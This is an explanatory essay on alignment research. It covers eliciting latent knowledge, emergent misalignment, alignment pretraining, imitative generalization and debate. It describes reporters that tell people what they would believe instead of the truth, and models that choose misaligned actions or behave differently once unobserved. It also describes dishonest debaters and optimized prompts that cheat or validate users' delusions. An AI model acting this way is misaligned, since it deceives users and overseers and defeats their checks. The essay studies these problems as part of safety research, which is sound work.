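*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in December 2021, gives a longer version of the problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault with one camera and many complicated devices. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each series of actions, and the AI takes the actions whose forecast looks best to people. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the trick somewhere, or it couldn't forecast the image so well. The problem is to train a second output, the reporter, that reveals the trick.

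The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to judge with confidence, and hope that it also answers honestly on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator, which is the intended result, converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person who saw the video would believe. Both have the same loss if people label every training case correctly, but the human simulator has a lower loss if people make even one mistake, because it copies the mistake.

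The comparison of lengths is less one-sided than it was in 2020. The direct translator could be simpler than the human simulator, because the simulator has to include a model of how people reason. But the simulator's size depends only on the human it imitates, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor, so imitation eventually becomes simpler. If a predictor represents the world in terms of atoms, its translator needs several layers of definitions to get to "diamond", and a larger predictor may use even stranger concepts.

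Favoring fast reporters looks more promising. The direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to reason from the video afresh. This helps only if the training questions are so hard that this reasoning takes a lot of computation. Training could also penalize reporters that wait for the predictor's last steps, since the predictor should work out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera shows. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a counterexample in which a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the diamond will be safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early can then say "safe" without waiting to see whether the diamond is stolen.

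ARC rejects a method once someone finds one plausible case in which it fails. The 2021 report therefore shows only that these methods could fail, not that training usually produces a human simulator.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes part of the argument precise. It considers agents that choose the best policy for the training objective under every change in their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of mistakes is learnable, every such agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. This second result assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that are equally capable on the training data. Real training has an inductive bias, so it does favor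 some agents, and experiments are needed to find out which.

### Which rule training picks

The closest test so far is of methods that try to get true answers from a model without reliable labels. Some use no labels and look for a pattern in the model that separates contradictory statements. Others train on easy questions and hope the training transfers to hard ones, as in the vault. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave such methods school math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change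 of tense.

In a second test, Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct. Except for some that combined many measurements, all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. They conclude that the methods mostly find whichever feature stands out most in the model's representation. This is close to Christiano's worry, since agreement with a person is one of the features the methods can find instead of truth. But the methods read answers from existing models through prompts or simple measurements of internal activity, and nobody trained a reporter to see whether it would become a human simulator.

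Truth can also be the feature that stands out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which models are much better than people. Five annotators reached 60% accuracy, and prompting a model with their labels brought out less of its ability than an unsupervised method did. The unsupervised method failed when the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, a preference no model could have found by looking for a concept it already had.

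A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior can start to behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money or bad advice in general, and both rules fit the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that the general rule is easier to learn. They tried 29 learning rate schedules to steer a 32-billion-parameter model away from the general rule, but none gave better behavior on other topics with a similar or lower training loss. However, training models on the most upvoted chemistry answers from a public forum also caused some broad misalignment, so part of the effect may come from models forgetting their earlier safety training rather than generalizing from bad advice.

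Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the bad behavior spreads unevenly. Before training, they measured how far each of 822 user prompts was from the planned training data in the model's internal representation. After training, prompts closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When they rewrote the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. These results don't fit the view that training simply picks the shortest rule. A network seems to extend what it learns to cases it already represents as similar, which developers can partly predict.

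### Whether human text supplies a human prior

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested how far training on human text gives a language model the expectations about AI that people would want it to have. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the material about AI. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as deciding whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to itself.

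The model that read ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate to 31%. When the researchers instead added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, about 1% of the total, it fell to 9%. Adding documents about AI systems that behave badly raised it to 51%. The good examples also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, so memorized scenarios don't fully explain the drop. After later training as assistants, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary one 34%.

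So human text does shape the prior, but by default it does so partly through people's fears and stories about AI. The 45% figure needs some caution, because a model that guessed between two options would score 50%. Tice and colleagues also point out that their models are small and that choosing between two written options is far simpler than acting in the world. The extra documents didn't protect models against emergent misalignment.

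None of these scenarios tests whether a model reports what it takes to be true when nobody can check. More text may not settle that. By Bayes' rule, if an honest reporter and a human simulator give the same probability to everything in the training text, the text leaves their relative probability unchanged. Even stories about AI systems that stay honest when no one is watching may not favor the honest reporter, because people wrote those stories and a good simulator of people would predict them too. Human text also teaches a model what people believe and find convincing, which is most of what a human simulator needs.

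## Learning the prior from human judgment

Christiano's remedy is to give the system a better prior from the start. He had considered many ways to accept a bad prior and work around its consequences, but he came to think this would be hard because a system tends to move from a worse method to a better one. He therefore wants a competitive prior, one good enough that no program learned inside the system can predictably outperform it. In the programming language example, an interpreter for a better language is worth adding only if one starts in the wasteful language.

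The standard for "outperform" is what people would believe on reflection, which nobody can write down. Christiano doesn't expect a network to match this standard, because any real network relies on layers of approximation and has limited computing power. He asks only that it do as well as those limits allow. If training finds an inner prior that predictably beats the outer one, those limits don't explain why the outer prior falls short, because training found a better one under the same limits.

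### The procedure

In *Learning the prior*, Christiano starts with a dataset D of questions with known answers and a set D* of new questions that may differ from those in D. For example, D might contain forecasts from the past few years, while D* might contain questions about the next few. The usual method fits a network to D and runs it on D*, so the network's inductive bias determines how it extrapolates.

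If D is small, a person can study it and then answer the new questions in D*. If D* is too large for a person to answer in full, the person can answer a random sample, and a network can learn to imitate those answers on the rest. The network then only has to generalize in the IID case, because the person has already generalized from D to D*.

The difficult case is when D has billions of examples, too many for anyone to study. Christiano's solution is a text Z, a few pages of background assumptions such as estimates of important quantities and rules for extending trends. The procedure has four steps.

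1. People rate how plausible different texts Z are, without looking at D. A model learns to imitate their ratings, which gives Prior(Z).
2. People take a question x from D, assume that Z is true, and judge how probable each answer y is. Another model, f(y | x, Z), learns to imitate these judgments.
3. A search looks for the text Z* that maximizes

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z).$$

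As the search reaches new texts, people rate and use those too, and both models train on the results. People then use Z* to answer a random sample of D*, and a final model learns from their answers to imitate them on the rest.

The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms. It treats the answers as independent once Z is fixed, so people can consider the examples one at a time. Beth Barnes worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI and renamed it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). She suggests asking people which of two texts is more likely, so that they don't have to state exact probabilities for Z.

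A commenter asked what would stop f from learning facts about the data, leaving Z with little to explain. Christiano replied that f never trains on the true answers. It learns only what a person would say given Z, so any fact that improves the predictions has to go into Z, where people can read and rate it.

Christiano also wants Z to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how many people each infected person infects. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) points out that the formula, as written, still selects the single most probable Z. Someone who gave 60% probability to one set of assumptions and 40% to another would use both to make a forecast. The formula would drop the less likely set unless Z itself described the uncertainty between the two.

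### Huskies on snow

Barnes explains the scheme with photographs of dogs. The labelers know what a breed is but can't identify the breeds. Every husky in D is on snow, while some huskies in D* are on grass. Two rules fit D equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, and the other is that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. An ordinary network may well learn the second rule and then misidentify the huskies on grass.

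Suppose that people give the description a prior of 0.01 and the snow rule a prior of 0.000001. These numbers are only illustrative. With equal fit, the sums over the photographs cancel, and the description wins by

$$\ln 0.01 - \ln 0.000001 \approx 9.2 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is a unit of natural logarithm. This makes it 10,000 times as probable as the snow rule.

That lead is fixed, but the evidence grows with every photograph. Someone who follows the description might hesitate between similar breeds and give the correct label a probability of only 0.90, while the snow rule gives it 0.99. The snow rule then gains ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095 nats, on the description with each photograph and overtakes it after 97. The human prior therefore protects against an absurd rule only if a sensible one fits nearly as well.

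A fuller text could solve this by explaining that the label refers to the dog and that the huskies in this collection happen to be on snow. It would fit the data as well as the snow rule does, and with a prior of only 0.0001 it would score 4.6 nats higher. But finding such a text could be difficult, since Barnes notes that searching over long texts is hard without a gradient to follow. She and Christiano suggest that people could propose candidate texts and a model could learn to imitate their proposals.

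Once the search has found a sensible text, labelers use it to label a random sample of D*, including huskies on grass, and the final model imitates their answers. In reply to a reader's question, Christiano said such a model would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. He explained that existing classifiers also imitate human labels and are vulnerable for the same reason.

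### What imitation leaves unsolved

The final model is still a neural network with a strange prior, which Christiano considers acceptable because the model faces only the IID case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter on the post, replied that a model could train on N answers, go on to answer 10N more questions, and give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N). Its chance of getting through training without one is

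$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10N}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90,$$

and on average it would give one catastrophic answer after training.

Christiano agreed that random sampling guarantees only average quality. To catch very rare failures, developers would need another method, such as adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make a model fail. He still thought the scheme was progress, because without it developers would not know enough to tell whether a given answer is good, however hard they search for failures.

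Rohin Shah, who summarized the proposal in his Alignment Newsletter, noted that the training gives a system an incentive to generalize as humans do but doesn't ensure that it will, so a hidden agent could still make errors at times that suit it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* makes the same point and adds that a model might learn to track the date or notice when nobody can modify it anymore. Questions asked after training would then differ from the training questions in a way the model could detect.

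Another commenter worried that the search for Z relies on networks whose prior nobody trusts. If that prior already favored an agent with its own goals, the agent would have a reason to steer the search toward a harmful Z that looked safe. The commenter thought this could be avoided only if the agent were too weak to do it or people understood Z well enough to notice.

### How large Z has to be

If the notes were a few pages long, the system could do only about as well as a person who had read them. Christiano pointed out that a person who had spent years practicing on D would do better. An ordinary network would also do better on many tasks, which would give developers a reason to use it instead.

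He therefore proposed that Z could be as large as a library. People would consult it through amplification or debate, in which AI systems help humans judge questions too large for them to judge alone. For example, two models could debate what to predict about x if everything in Z were true, quoting only the relevant passages. If Z were trillions of words long, another model could represent it by producing any requested part.

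About a year later, Christiano had moved away from this idea. He expected Z to be roughly the same size as the network's weights, because the weights are already a compressed form of what the network learned from D, and Z only has to compete with them. But he also thought Z might have to look a lot like the weights, which would make the scheme "really hard" and perhaps "just a reframing of the original problem". He decided to work first on the case where people have plenty of time to examine a Z of that size.

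Barnes had already suggested a Z of this kind, a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that neuron 327 detects dog ears. Someone who trusts the notes can run the network and use its results without following every calculation. Even a blind person could label photographs this way, whereas a purely written Z would need instructions for finding edges pixel by pixel.

The notes could be wrong, though. A note that calls the snow detector a husky detector fits D perfectly. Barnes hopes Prior(Z) would expose the mistake, because people would see the supposed husky detector respond to snow with no contribution from ears, tail or fur, and rate the combination implausible. This requires them to understand the network well enough to notice the mismatch.

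The same requirement applies to Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, use interpretability tools to study what it has learned, and apply that knowledge without deploying the network. According to Barnes, Microscope AI first trains a network and then extracts something people can understand from it, while imitative generalization searches directly among things people can understand. *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether the two become the same proposal if Z has to resemble the weights. It also quotes a 2021 interview in which Barnes said that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, although impractical versions would do roughly the right thing.

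### Rating a library

People can use a large Z without reading most of it, because labeling one photograph requires only the passages on similar dogs. Rating Z is harder, because Prior(Z) is the probability that all of Z is true. This probability is zero if any statement in Z is certainly false. If Z consists of a thousand independent statements, each with a probability of 0.999, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

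Real statements often aren't independent. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) gives the example of several ways of saying that a husky is a big, fluffy dog like a wolf, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all of them are true is still about 0.9, because they are nearly the same claim. Adding the unrelated statement that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.8.

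A rater who mistakenly treated 100 such paraphrases as independent would get 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, instead of 0.9. This error of 10.4 nats is larger than the lead that the description of huskies had over the snow rule.

Sorting the statements into independent groups would help, but Irving doubts that clear groups exist. He expects Z to be a network that generates statements, and such networks usually represent sentences as points in a continuous space. Moving in small steps from the husky sentence to the tomato sentence would produce a long series of sentences, each closely related to the next, with no obvious place to divide them into groups.

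People handle complicated sets of claims by considering a few at a time. Irving hoped that the probability of Z might follow from the probabilities of small sets of statements, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a simple counterexample. It uses a roll of a four-sided die and three events, each containing two of the four results.

| Events | Probability of any two together | Probability of all three together |
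|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/4 | 0 |

Someone who knew only the probabilities of single events and pairs of events couldn't tell the two cases apart, so a dishonest debater could cite those figures to make an impossible combination look plausible.

Shah thought ordinary debate might be enough. If two debaters disagree about the probability of Z, they can split Z in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat until they reach a single sentence. Irving objected that this seems to assume that the probability of Z follows from the probabilities of pairs of statements. Shah answered that the last sentence would need further debate, because its probability depends on everything else in Z and a human couldn't judge that directly. Neither knew what such a debate would look like, and Irving took this as evidence that a workable one might not exist.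 He also worried that a debater could make whichever part of Z was under discussion seem probable, even if the probabilities of all the alternatives added up to more than 1.

Hubinger suggested letting debaters cite what their opponent would have said on another question. This would expose a model that assumes supply responds strongly to price when it supports economic stimulus, but assumes that it doesn't when it supports a higher minimum wage. The method works only if someone can briefly show a human the inconsistency. In a later comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving still saw no way for people to understand statistical knowledge without some simplifying assumption. Safety would then require either that the assumption's errors stay within known margins, or that a solution to eliciting latent knowledge restrict the model to acting on what people can understand.

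### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A large Z also inherits the weaknesses of debate. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges (*Debate update*, 2020) and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for these obfuscated arguments, which they thought might seriously limit both debate and amplification. If a debater defends a false Z with a thousand-step argument, an honest opponent may know that one step is wrong but be unable to say which.

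*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing who has to find the flaw. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins. For example, if a prover submits code with a bug that neither side can locate, the estimator can give the prover's claims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

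Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can also always win if it can find a stable way to break up the claim, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion. If it can't, the protocol rejects its argument even if the argument is correct. The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

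This is progress on obfuscation, but the stability condition may exclude the question Christiano needs answered. If the thousand independent statements each had a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.999, the chance that all were true would fall from 0.37 to about 0.00004. An honest prover would have to argue for Z in a way that didn't depend on such small differences in probability.

### Partial tests

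Researchers have tested parts of Christiano's scheme, mostly without intending to. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) describes a system with a prior over hypotheses written in ordinary language. The system translates each hypothesis into computer code to calculate how well it explains the examples. Ellis adjusts the prior until the system's conclusions match human judgments, whereas under Christiano's scheme people would rate the hypotheses themselves. The hypotheses stay readable, unlike in attempts to distill a chosen prior into a network's starting parameters.

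Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested whether a system can store what it learns in text. They used a method called GEPA. A language model attempts a set of tasks, then a second model reads the attempts and their scores and rewrites the first model's instructions. The process repeats with the best versions of the instructions, and the first model's weights never change. In all three of their settings, the scoring rule rewarded bad behavior. One rule rewarded agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if the user had a record of trusting AI advice.

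When the resulting instructions caused frequent cheating, they described it in a large majority of cases. Models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. The instructions for the delusion setting were, in plain English, to check the user's history, then either debunk or validate the suspicion. Deleting such passages reduced cheating and improved performance on the intended task.

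In two of the three settings, however, no set of readable instructions scored as well as reinforcement learning. Examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Christiano expected this competitiveness problem, since some of what a network learns may be hard to put into words. Some deletions also left behind phrases that still encouraged cheating. When a hint took the form of a fake grading script, an instruction describing the model as a "logic engine" built to work with such scripts made it copy the script's answer more often.

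In June 2026, a commenter on LessWrong connected Biddulph and Carroll's work to imitative generalization, and knew of no other experiments on the idea. The resemblance is only partial, because GEPA searches for text that scores well, which corresponds to the sum in Christiano's formula, but no part of the search corresponds to Prior(Z). Biddulph and Carroll used a language model to remove implausible or harmful instructions after the search, though they think a person could do it.

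*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tests whether stating the hypotheses changes how a model generalizes. In the paper's number game, a program produces numbers such as 2, 16 and 4, and the player must say whether it would also produce 12. People tend to infer that the rule is powers of two, though even numbers would also fit. Up to 100, there are 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers. If the program picks numbers at random from those its rule allows, these three are about 364 times as probable under the powers-of-two rule as under the even-numbers rule ((50/7)^3).

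Given only the task, the five language models showed little sign of this reasoning. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people. The researchers then listed properties of each number in the prompt, such as being even, a perfect square or a power of two. With this list, GPT-4o preferred the narrowest rule about as strongly as people did, and its preference grew similarly with more examples. It could already identify almost all of these properties, so the list mainly directed it to the relevant hypotheses. The smaller models improved less consistently.

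Padmanabhan and colleagues don't discuss Christiano's scheme, but their result supports the step in which a model learns to answer as a person would given Z. The result covers only short lists of familiar properties, and no system had to search for the number game's 33 possible rules, because the researchers took them from Joshua Tenenbaum's 1999 work on human learning.
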